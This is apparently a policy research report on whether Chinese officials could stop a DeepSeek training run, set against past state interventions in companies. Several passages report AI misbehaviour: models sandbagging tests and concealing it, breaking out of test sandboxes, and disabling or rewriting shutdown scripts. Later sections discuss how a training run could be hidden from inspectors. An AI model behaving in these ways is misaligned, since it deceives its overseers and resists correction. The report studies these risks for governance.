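By February 2022 the number of tutoring centres teaching school subjects had fallen from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000, according to the Ministry of Education. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, wrote that the company had dismissed 60,000 people. New Oriental survived by teaching older students and adults, and by selling farm produce through live streams. Some parents hired private tutors instead, and officials found lessons in people's homes much harder to detect than classes at tutoring centres.

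The policy was written and public from the start, though it was not a statute. It made New Oriental's business model unlawful for every company, so there was no decision against New Oriental itself that it could contest.

### Video-game approvals

A company needs government approval to publish a video game in China and charge for it. Officials suspended approvals from late March to December 2018, and again from late July 2021 to April 2022. They published no decision to begin either freeze. Companies worked out what was happening when the usual lists of newly approved games stopped appearing.

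The 2018 freeze began as the Party's propaganda department was taking over game approvals from a state agency, so part of the delay may have been administrative. The second freeze came during a campaign against children's gaming. In August 2021 regulators limited under-18s to three hours of online games in a normal week.

Games that already had approval stayed on sale, and studios could keep developing new ones. Tencent ran its mobile version of *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* for more than a year without being able to charge players. In May 2019 it replaced the game with a similar one that had approval.

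A long enough freeze on approvals can still end development. About 14,000 game-related companies closed or cancelled their registrations in the second half of 2021, according to the state-run newspaper Securities Daily. That figure includes companies that would have closed anyway, but small studios clearly had trouble paying staff when they could not sell their new games. Large companies such as Tencent could rely on income from their older games.

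### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In mid-2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025.

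China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March, officials called two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office.

On 27 April, 119 days after Meta's purchase of Manus, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal and required the parties to withdraw. The statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the statement gave no reasons and referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. That wording suited officials who regarded the business as Chinese regardless of where its head office was.

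*The Meta-Manus deal*, by Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes the order as probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under China's 2021 investment review rules. The rules let officials make the parties restore the situation that existed before a deal. The order was written and had a legal basis, but the companies had no ordinary way to contest it because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes decisions from such reviews final.

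Meta complied in stages, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership. Other users could keep using Manus without interruption.

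By September the founders were back in charge of Manus, and Tencent was discussing becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). The company's ownership was still unsettled. Officials had forced Meta to give up a business based outside mainland China, but they hadn't tried to stop the AI work. Manus told users in August that it was preparing new features.

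The reported exit bans probably helped, because Meta had bought Manus partly for its people and two of the most important could not leave China. Meta also had other reasons to comply, including its revenue from Chinese advertisers.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What stopped | Time from notice to stop | How officials did it | Written decision | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neihan Duanzi, 2018 | A joke app | Hours | Order to the company | Same day, citing no law | ByteDance's other main apps |
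| Ant, 2020 | A share listing | One day after the summons | Suspension by the stock exchange | Same day, citing listing rules | Payments and lending |
| DiDi, 2021 | New users and app downloads | New users at once, downloads two days later | Public orders to DiDi and app stores | Notices at the time, penalty a year later | Rides for existing users |
| Tutoring, 2021 | For-profit lessons in school subjects | About five months | Joint Party and state policy | General policy at the start | Other courses and private lessons |
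| Game approvals, 2018 and 2021 | New games | No notice given | Officials withheld approvals | None published | Approved games and development |
| Manus, 2026 | Meta's ownership | Six to fifteen weeks after the order | Investment review, with reported exit bans | Four months after the purchase | The product and its development |

The table supports the common claim that Beijing can stop a private company's business within days, but only for a single product, a listing or new sign-ups. The quick cases each required one simple step: ByteDance switched off an app, the exchange suspended a listing, and app stores removed a download. Ending an industry or reversing a merger involved staff, customers and contracts, and took months even though the companies obeyed.

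Counting the time from the notice also makes officials look faster than they were. Ant's suspension came ten days after Ma's speech, and state television had criticised Toutiao twelve days before Neihan Duanzi closed. The CAC had tried for weeks to delay DiDi's listing but failed.

The quick stops usually came with a public written order or notice, even when officials had apparently decided in private beforehand. The clearest exception is the game freezes, where officials only had to withhold something companies needed. The app-store removals of 9 April 2018 may be another, since no agency took public responsibility for them. These cases are therefore weak evidence that an unwritten instruction alone can make a company quickly stop something valuable. But if companies complied quietly with such instructions, the public record would rarely show it.

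The evidence is even weaker that Beijing used Party organisations or special management shares to stop these companies. ByteDance and Alibaba sold 1% stakes to the state only two or three years after Beijing intervened, and DiDi was still discussing one in 2021. Zhang promised to strengthen Party building at ByteDance as part of his apology, so the promise was a result of the closure. No source describes a Party secretary playing a part in any of these cases.

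The Party's leaders and central bodies still mattered a great deal. Xi and other leaders reportedly took an interest in Ant, a Party commission approved the tutoring policy, and the propaganda department controlled game approvals. They acted through regulators, a stock exchange and published policies, which could affect a company whether or not it had a Party branch.

### Cases of stopped research

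In these cases, officials stopped only activities that were visible from outside the company. There are few public cases of officials stopping research, which outsiders usually cannot see.

The best-known case is that of He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a public university in Shenzhen who altered the genes of human embryos to make children resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting such embryos. He began recruiting couples in March 2017, and official investigators later found that he had used forged ethics papers and avoided supervision. The project had run for about 20 months, and twin girls had been born, when MIT Technology Review revealed it on 25 November 2018.

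The national health commission ordered an investigation the next day, and on 29 November the science ministry said it had told those involved to suspend their research. The university dismissed He in January 2019. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A third child had been born by then, from a pregnancy that began before the suspension.

Officials stopped He within four days of his work becoming public, but they had apparently missed it for 20 months. He was also breaking an existing rule while working at a state institution, and scientists around the world condemned him. A lab training an ordinary language model would be doing something legal that the government encourages.

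A less famous case is closer to an order against a private company. In September 2015 the science ministry penalised a subsidiary of BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen, for a study with a Shanghai hospital and the University of Oxford. The partners lacked the approval China required for international research on its citizens' genetic material, and the subsidiary had sent some of the data abroad online. The ministry ordered it to stop the study immediately and destroy the samples and data that had not left China. The ministry published the penalty only three years later.

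The BGI case shows that officials can order a company to end a research project, and that the public may not hear about it for years. But the officials issued a written decision under approval rules that have no equivalent for AI training.

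## What officials would know and whether they would want a halt

Chinese officials apparently missed He Jiankui's embryo experiment for 20 months, and they could also miss a dangerous model in training. They would probably know that a lab as famous as DeepSeek was training something large, but they would depend on the lab to tell them what the model could do. Even if they knew the model was dangerous, they might not want to stop it. Since 2025 China's leaders have spoken more openly about the risk of losing control of AI, but they have also treated fast AI development as a national goal. No senior leader is known to have proposed slowing down a Chinese lab.

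### What reaches officials from a lab

Learning that a training run exists is much easier than learning that a model is dangerous. A large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and costs a lot of money, so several outsiders may notice it. But finding out whether the half-finished model can break into computer networks requires testing a saved copy, and during training only the lab's staff and people they let in can do that.

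The CAC learns most from the filing and security assessment for public AI services. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) cites this system as evidence that China already regulates AI extensively. The system gives the CAC a good deal of information about products, but a lab files when it is preparing to launch a service, and by then the training run is usually over. The filing rules don't cover models kept inside the company.

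Officials admit that their tests have gaps. In September 2026 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the third version of its AI safety framework, drafted under the CAC's guidance, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, said that China still needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A researcher in the same report said that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. Much of what regulators know would therefore start with the company's own tests.

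A model may also distort its own test results. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that some models recognised they were being tested, deliberately performed worse and concealed what they had done. A regulator could test such a model competently and still miss a dangerous ability.

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and the NDRC's call for developers to disclose incidents is still only a plan. Even so, some incidents could alert officials before a model is released. TC260 describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real systems to improve their scores. If a DeepSeek model did this, the owner of the other system might complain before DeepSeek told anyone. But if a model had only become very good at planning cyberattacks, there would be no incident to report.

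Beijing might also hear about an incident from Washington. According to Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), the two governments agreed during Xi's visit in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Americans probably know little about unreleased Chinese models, so they would be more likely to report an American accident. That could still prompt Chinese officials to ask DeepSeek whether it was doing similar work.

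A Party member on DeepSeek's engineering team might know both that a training run was under way and how the model was doing in tests. But a warning from that person would pass through a Party secretary and local officials, who might not understand why a particular test score mattered.

The national AI fund can ask to inspect accounts, but these do not include test results. Investors can learn more by talking to managers. In July 2026 Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) published what it presented as a lightly edited transcript of more than three hours of discussion between Liang and investors. In it, Liang explained his technical plans and his reasons for open-sourcing models. It is unclear whether anyone from the fund was there. A founder raising money also has little reason to volunteer that the next model looks dangerous.

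A data-centre operator that rents chips to a lab can see how many the lab is using and for how long. Steady use of thousands of linked chips would suggest a training run, though the operator would not normally know what the model was learning. DeepSeek also has access to machines within its corporate group. High-Flyer, which is part of that group, had invested more than 1 billion yuan in two computing clusters by 2021, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. If DeepSeek trained a model on those clusters, no outside cloud company could tell officials about it.

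| Channel | Would it reveal an internal training run? | Would it reveal a dangerous capability before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Filings and tests for public services | Rarely, because the model is usually finished | Possibly, if the tests cover it and the model does not conceal it |
| Incident reports | Only if the run causes an incident | Only after something has gone wrong |
| Party members' reports | Yes, if a member knows and reports it | Possibly, if the member sees and understands the test results |
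| A state shareholder | Heavy spending would suggest one | Only if managers mention it |
| Outside data-centre operators | Probably, from the use of chips | No |

A lab that wanted to continue could keep its test results private, so officials are most likely to hear about a dangerous capability from a lab that is already worried about it. That lab could pause the training run itself. If DeepSeek published the model's weights, any researcher could test the model, but by then other people would already have copies.

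### DeepSeek's dealings with officials

Liang could tell senior officials about a danger himself. In January 2025 he attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang consulted experts, and the next month he attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Both were general meetings about policy and the economy, so neither was a natural place to discuss a particular training run. But they gave Liang contacts well above the local officials who supervise the company day to day.

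DeepSeek's relations with its home province looked cooler at the time. On 13 February 2025 Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, held a symposium on technology policy with local companies, including Alibaba's cloud business and the robot maker Unitree, but DeepSeek did not attend. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) treated it as implausible that the province had not invited its most famous start-up, and said DeepSeek had more likely declined. The consultancy suggested that DeepSeek preferred to keep a low profile, or saw little use in the meeting because the province could not solve its shortage of computing power.

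Trivium China infers this only from the company's absence from the symposium. Liang may have had another commitment, or officials may have met him separately. Even if Trivium China is right, skipping a symposium is much less risky than refusing an order. The provincial government was reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors that spring, so any distance between the company and officials does not seem to have lasted.

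Other signs of official favour are weaker than they look. The science ministry named a High-Flyer affiliate a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023, but the Jamestown Foundation notes that 8,463 companies in Zhejiang received that title in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023. The foundation also found no evidence for online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, was behind DeepSeek.

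DeepSeek's work on technical standards is a more useful link. Its Beijing subsidiary was one of thirty main drafters of a plan for a national data-security standard in 2023. In 2026 the company also helped draft a TC260 guideline on AI ethics and safety, which calls for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The guideline covers AI applications, so drafting it would not have required DeepSeek to disclose anything about unreleased models, but officials with questions about those models would probably know whom to contact at the company.

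### What Chinese leaders have said about losing control

The Party can address most of its worries about AI without stopping a training run. Officials can close a chatbot service if they fear it will spread forbidden political content, and they can block the release of a valuable model if they fear foreigners will get hold of it. They would want to stop the training itself only if they worried about what the model could do inside the lab, or doubted that the lab could keep it there.

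Leaders' public statements have moved towards that worry. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member who heads the Party's science and technology commission, warned that reckless competition between countries over AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That July, Li Qiang called for a global framework to govern AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists both statements. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, compiled the list to show that China was willing to cooperate, so it leaves out statements that suggest otherwise.

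In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi went further and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with speed and stability. A Xinhua commentary explained that speed was necessary for development, and that the horse might run wild without reins.

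TC260 described the danger in more technical terms two months later. Its framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and may progress beyond what people can foresee and control. It mentions models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. It also calls for timely measures against risks to human survival, which could justify stopping a dangerous run. But the framework is not binding, and the same set of principles makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

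The strongest warning came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. An essay signed Qing Yuan said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* repeated the passage on its website eleven days later, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

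*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

The *Qiushi* essay proposes remedies much milder than its warning. They include better tools for detecting risks, emergency response systems and red lines, but also room for industry to experiment. The essay recommends that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health, but does not call for anyone to slow down.

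In a January 2026 dialogue in People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, Zeng Yi, a prominent scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that slowing AI development slightly to build solid safety foundations would be better than rushing into disaster (彭 and 曾 (2026)). According to AI Safety in China, Zeng also co-led a report for a CAC-organised conference, and the report mentions risks to human survival. Officials have therefore given his views a platform, though they haven't adopted his suggestion to slow down.

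### Reasons to keep going

Rivalry with the United States is probably Chinese officials' strongest reason not to stop a lab. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed working with China to slow development of the most advanced AI. Channing Lee writes that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability".

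Beijing could reject a foreign proposal and still stop a Chinese lab for its own reasons. But China alone would then bear the disadvantages of stopping, while American labs carried on. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, argues in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that if either China or the United States refuses to be bound, other countries have little reason to slow down on their own. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing similar reasoning from Americans, who say their country cannot slow down because China will not.

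Talks between the two governments have not changed this so far. In September, the governments did not agree to slow anything down. After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found that China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

Xi's economic plans also depend on AI. The national "AI Plus" programme aims to spread it through industry, services and daily life, and Xi valued the core AI industries at a trillion yuan or more. This gives officials a strong reason to oppose a general halt but a weaker reason to oppose stopping a single training run, because factories and offices could keep using the models they already had.

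Halting DeepSeek would be more embarrassing because it is one of the country's best-known successes. In an essay published in September 2026, Zhou Li presents the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as a collective breakthrough that challenges the closed, expensive models of leading American companies. But China now has several strong labs, so losing one model would set the country back less than in early 2025. A halt at DeepSeek alone would also do little for safety if Moonshot and Zhipu kept training similar models.

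City officials have their own reasons to protect local companies. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in February 2025 the Party secretaries of all 13 of Hangzhou's districts announced their goals for the year, many of which concerned the "six little dragons", a group of local technology companies that includes DeepSeek. Officials who have publicly tied their plans to a company have reason to play down bad news about it. They could not overrule Beijing, but Beijing might rely on them to find out what was happening at DeepSeek.

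DeepSeek also works in Beijing, where its subsidiary employs between 100 and 499 people, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Hangzhou officials may therefore know less about the company's research than the location of its headquarters suggests.

### What specialists expect

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China was the only specialist in DigiChina's collection of comments on Xi's July speech who plainly predicted tighter regulation, and none of the specialists predicted an order to stop a training run. Schaefer expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. These tests could reveal some dangers that officials now miss and give them a reason to keep a model off the market, but they would come too late to stop its training.

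Arcesati doubted that Chinese leaders shared the international AI safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. She found that official calls for "controllability" could also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The *Qiushi* essay, published four months later, describes misaligned goals directly. Her doubt is therefore harder to sustain for the Party's theorists, but it still applies to the officials who would decide on a halt.

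Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real shift in Beijing's attitude. She wrote that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models were well behind, but take it more seriously now that Chinese labs are approaching the frontier. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

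The labs' own plans are a test of how far this shift has gone. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". This is close to what TC260 and *Qiushi* warn about, but no public report describes officials telling either company to stop. Officials may have raised concerns privately, or they may consider the plans less ambitious than they sound.

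Officials may also be less willing to act early if they are confident that the state could deal with an emergency. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who believe that would work have less reason to interrupt a promising project over a danger that might never appear. The reports of models disabling shutdown scripts give them reason to be less confident.

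Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology and industrial policy, thinks Beijing's priorities could change. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he argues that Chinese policymakers became convinced for themselves that climate change was dangerous after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. The comparison is encouraging, but stopping a training run would bring no reward comparable to those of cutting emissions, which also helped China rely less on imported fuel and build large export industries.

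A serious accident at a Chinese lab could change officials' minds faster than foreign arguments, because it would show them that the danger was real and which company to contact. If a lab's own engineers warned them before anything had gone wrong, officials could more easily doubt the warning and would weigh it against the reasons to continue.

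## A halt at DeepSeek, step by step

Suppose China's leaders decide to stop a training run at DeepSeek without issuing a legal decision. If the founder, Liang Wenfeng, cooperated, his engineers could probably stop the run within a day of the first phone call. Keeping it stopped for months would be much harder, because DeepSeek would still have its staff, its chips and a saved copy of the model. No halt of this kind is on record, so the times and outcomes here are inferred from earlier cases and public information about the company.

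### Where DeepSeek's computers are

To check that a run has stopped, officials need to know where it was happening. No public source gives a full list of DeepSeek's sites. The best-documented one is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing, where electricity is cheap and the cold climate helps cool the machines. DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs there in April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). The work included maintaining clusters of AI servers, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. DeepSeek's own staff therefore probably look after at least some of the machines.

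It is less clear who owns the buildings. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the city's data bureau lists DeepSeek among the companies with projects to train large models there, and infers that DeepSeek has so far used other companies' data halls. Caixin Global (2026) counts DeepSeek among the companies that have built computing infrastructure in the city. Both could be right if DeepSeek has put its own servers in rented halls. Alibaba's cloud business runs nearly half of the city's data centres, so DeepSeek may be renting from a competitor, though no source names its landlord.

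Chinese officials may not know about all of DeepSeek's chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, which smugglers had taken out of data centres abroad and shipped to China in pieces (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Two months later a senior American official said these chips were probably in DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia data centre, but would not explain how the US government knew (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but if they are right, DeepSeek has had good reason to keep some chips out of any inventory.

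DeepSeek also plans a much larger site in Ulanqab. It would use about a gigawatt of power, split between DeepSeek's own buildings and leased ones, and its first machines would start running in late 2027 or early 2028, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). TechNode (2026) adds that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them. For now, a halt would have to cover DeepSeek's existing machines in Ulanqab, the clusters owned by its parent, High-Flyer, and anything DeepSeek rents elsewhere.

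The location affects who could cut the power. Huxiu says the company running Ulanqab's grid belongs to the Inner Mongolia regional government and is separate from the national grid companies. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, have no authority over it, so national leaders who wanted a power cut as a backup would have to send a second order to a different region. Some data centres in the area also buy electricity directly from wind or solar plants over a dedicated line. If DeepSeek's new site did the same, officials would also have to get the power plant to cut its supply.

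### From the leaders to the machines

| Step | What must happen | Plausible time | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Leaders agree on what to stop and who will deliver the message | Days or weeks | They disagree about the danger, or leave the target vague |
| Beijing to Zhejiang and Hangzhou | A senior official telephones the provincial Party secretary, who contacts the city | Hours | Local leaders soften the message or play for time |
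| Local officials to Liang | They telephone or summon him | Hours | He asks for written instructions or appeals to other officials |
| Liang to the engineers | He tells the team to stop | Minutes to a day | He stops only the run that officials named |
| The engineers to the cluster | They save the model and end the computation | Minutes | They continue the work on other machines |
| Confirmation | Someone checks and reports to Beijing | Days | Officials have only the company's word |

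The leaders' discussion would probably take longest. Ten days passed between Jack Ma's speech and the suspension of Ant's listing, and officials only had to read a speech and a prospectus. For DeepSeek, they would have to judge a technical warning and decide exactly what to forbid. A lab normally runs many computations at once, including the main training run, shorter runs that teach the model to follow instructions, and small experiments. An order to "stop the big model" would leave Liang to decide which of these it covered.

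The message could also weaken on its way down. If a member of the Standing Committee wanted all work on the new model to end, the provincial secretary might tell Hangzhou that Beijing was very worried about the model, and a city official might then advise Liang to slow down. Nobody would have lied, but Liang would not have been told to stop. National leaders could avoid this by phoning Liang, who has already met Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang. They would still need local officials to check on the company afterwards, and those officials would be less useful if they had not heard the original instruction.

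Liang is clearly the person to call because he controls about nine-tenths of the votes, although a formal document might name someone else. Exovera's company profile, *DeepSeek* (2025), lists Pei Tian as the legal representative and general manager in January 2025. Liang might be hard to persuade, since officials would be asking him to interrupt what he cares about most. Guiji Guancha Pro describes him as focused on artificial general intelligence, with no older internet business to distract him. But his engineers could save the model before stopping, which gives him a reason to agree quickly and wait for officials to change their minds.

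The engineers would probably do as Liang told them. Exovera reports that DeepSeek had 139 research and development staff and that all its researchers reported directly to him. The company may have added managers since, but at that size he could reach the whole team in one meeting. The staff might not know whether the instruction came from the company or the state. The Next Web describes that distinction as already blurred in their travel restrictions.

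Ending the computation is simple. Engineers tell the software that manages the cluster to stop the job, which frees the chips for other work. A model in the main phase of training normally couldn't interfere, because it has no access to the controls of the machines it runs on, and the engineers could also switch those machines off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a finished DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's external safeguards and 12% of the time with them. That finding would matter more at a lab that let AI agents manage its cluster.

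If everyone cooperated, a halt could therefore take no more than a day from the first telephone call to the end of the computation. ByteDance's closure of its joke app and Ant's suspended listing show that Chinese companies and institutions can move that fast. But both cases involved a written order, and the public could see the result. DiDi, which had received only unwritten guidance, went ahead with its New York listing.

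### What each lever could do

In the next table, "start" means a lever could start the halt, "enforce" means it could keep the halt in place if DeepSeek wanted to resume, and "report" means it could only help officials find out what DeepSeek was doing. The entries are judgements about DeepSeek and could differ for a lab with a powerful state shareholder.

| Lever | Closing a public service | Blocking a model's release | Stopping a training run | Ending a research programme |
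|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | Report only | Report only | Report only | Report only |
| Shareholding | Report only | Report only | Report only, through spending | Report only, through spending |
| Window guidance | Start | Start | Start | Start |
| Pressure on individuals | Start, and enforce while it lasts | Start, and enforce while it lasts | Start, but enforce only against those people | Start, but enforce only against those people |
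| Cutting computing power | Start and enforce | None of the three | Start, and enforce at known sites | Start, and enforce at known sites |

Party discipline would not apply to most of the people who run AI labs. WireScreen found seven Party members on a February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, and only one of the seven was a chief executive. Its count may have missed people who do not publicize their membership, but even a member at DeepSeek would be more useful to officials as an informant than as an enforcer.

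The shareholding row refers to the national AI fund, which held 0.39% of DeepSeek after the November registration, according to China.com's *梁文锋股权被稀释* (2026). With so few votes, the fund could do little more than inspect the accounts, which would probably not show heavy spending until weeks after it happened.

Window guidance could start any of the four halts if Liang chose to comply, but officials would need some other threat to enforce one. They could put pressure on individuals, though this works only on people they know about and can reach. It could also backfire, because if investigators detained Liang, they would remove the one person with the authority to tell every researcher to stop.

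Cutting off computing power requires the least cooperation. It would shut down the chatbot, which needs thousands of chips to answer users, and interrupt a training run at any site officials had identified. It would do little to prevent a release, because uploading a finished model takes an internet connection and very little computing.

### Checking that the work has not resumed

Once the run had stopped, officials would have to make sure that DeepSeek did not continue it somewhere else. The amount of computing that a lab would need to hide can be quite small. DeepSeek's V3 model of late 2024 took 2.664 million chip-hours for its main phase of training, according to figures from its technical report that Exovera reproduces. At that rate, 2,000 chips could do the work in

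2,664,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1,332 hours, or about 55 days.

The planned site in Ulanqab would have 80 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. The comparison is rough, because V3 trained on a different chip and DeepSeek's newer models probably need much more computing. Still, a secret run of V3's size could occupy just over 1% of the machines at a large site while the rest legitimately answered users' questions. Inspectors who saw only that the site was running and using electricity could not tell what those few machines were doing.

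Officials inside China could do much better than that if DeepSeek let them. They could ask for the cluster's job records, station an engineer in the control room, or have the landlord report which machines were exchanging large amounts of data. But DeepSeek's engineers keep the job records and could alter them, and the local officials who normally supervise the company may not know what to look for. Without a written decision, inspectors would also have no clear right to stay in the building for months.

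DeepSeek could also continue its work under another name. Exovera lists eight companies and partnerships in High-Flyer's group, including DeepSeek. An instruction to DeepSeek alone might not stop a sister company from hiring its engineers and loading the saved model onto High-Flyer's machines. Officials would have to cover the whole group and any foreign data centre where its staff rented chips. There is no evidence that DeepSeek would try any of this, but officials would have to plan for it if they thought the model was dangerous.

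Foreign observers would know much less. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* uses satellite images and a model of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one large data centre in the same city, but it can establish only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips there. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86 that researchers have verified from open sources, and attributes the low number to the difficulty of checking. In satellite images, a site that has stopped training would look much like one that has switched to serving customers.

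### Holding the halt for months

A lab that stopped because of a telephone call would have no standard to meet and perhaps no date for restarting. Liang might ask every week whether the problem was over, and the official who called him might not know or might not want to decide. A company that stops voluntarily, by contrast, usually knows what has to happen before it restarts. Liu reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its own safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

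The request itself could also become unclear. 凤凰网科技 reports that under DeepSeek's December risk policy, the company may respond to an unacceptable danger by delaying a release, using a different version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. Engineers usually remove an ability by training the model further, so DeepSeek could restart training and sincerely describe it as making the model safer. Officials might accept that if they had asked only for the danger to end, rather than for training to stop.

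DeepSeek's plans to sell shares would also complicate a halt. 刘 mentions market reports that it intended to submit a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Investors would want to know if the government had forbidden the company to train its next model, and securities rules normally require a company to disclose something so important. Unless the halt lasted only a few days, officials would have to let DeepSeek disclose it, delay the listing, or keep it from investors.

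DeepSeek could afford to pay an idle research team for a long time, so a halt would not quickly put it under financial pressure. Its researchers might still leave. Travel limits can stop them from moving to California, but they could join Moonshot or Alibaba and take their ideas with them. The halt would then weaken DeepSeek while the research it was meant to end continued at another lab.

### Stopping every lab at once

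Officials who feared a whole type of model would have to stop every lab that could build one, because stopping DeepSeek alone would give its competitors an advantage. The five independent labs that WireScreen follows are in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai, and have different controlling shareholders. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other large companies also train models. Private calls would have to reach all these companies within a few days, passing through officials with different local interests.

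A halt would be almost impossible to keep secret. WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five independent labs and Alibaba in three. Both companies also develop competing models. News that one lab had stopped would soon reach the others, and each would want to know whether the rest had really stopped. No lab could check without letting competitors see its own machines.

The video-game freezes stopped every studio from selling new games because each game needed government approval. AI training has no such approval stage. Officials would have to create one by deciding how large a training run must be to fall under the rules and who has to report it. They could deliver those rules orally, but companies would probably understand them differently. A workable halt across the industry would need written rules, even if officials kept them secret.

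Cutting the power to Ulanqab would not reliably halt AI training either, because labs with machines in other cities could carry on. By the end of June 2026, 68 companies had signed agreements for 89 data-centre projects in the city, according to Huxiu. A blackout there would also disrupt shops, phone services and stored data.

### Models that DeepSeek has already published

Officials can stop DeepSeek from publishing a model, but they cannot recall one whose weights are already public. Most of DeepSeek's published models carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how widely Chinese open models have spread worldwide. Beijing could make DeepSeek delete its own download page and order Chinese websites to remove their copies. Foreign companies, universities and individuals would keep theirs, and Chinese users who had saved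 the files could hide them on an ordinary hard drive.

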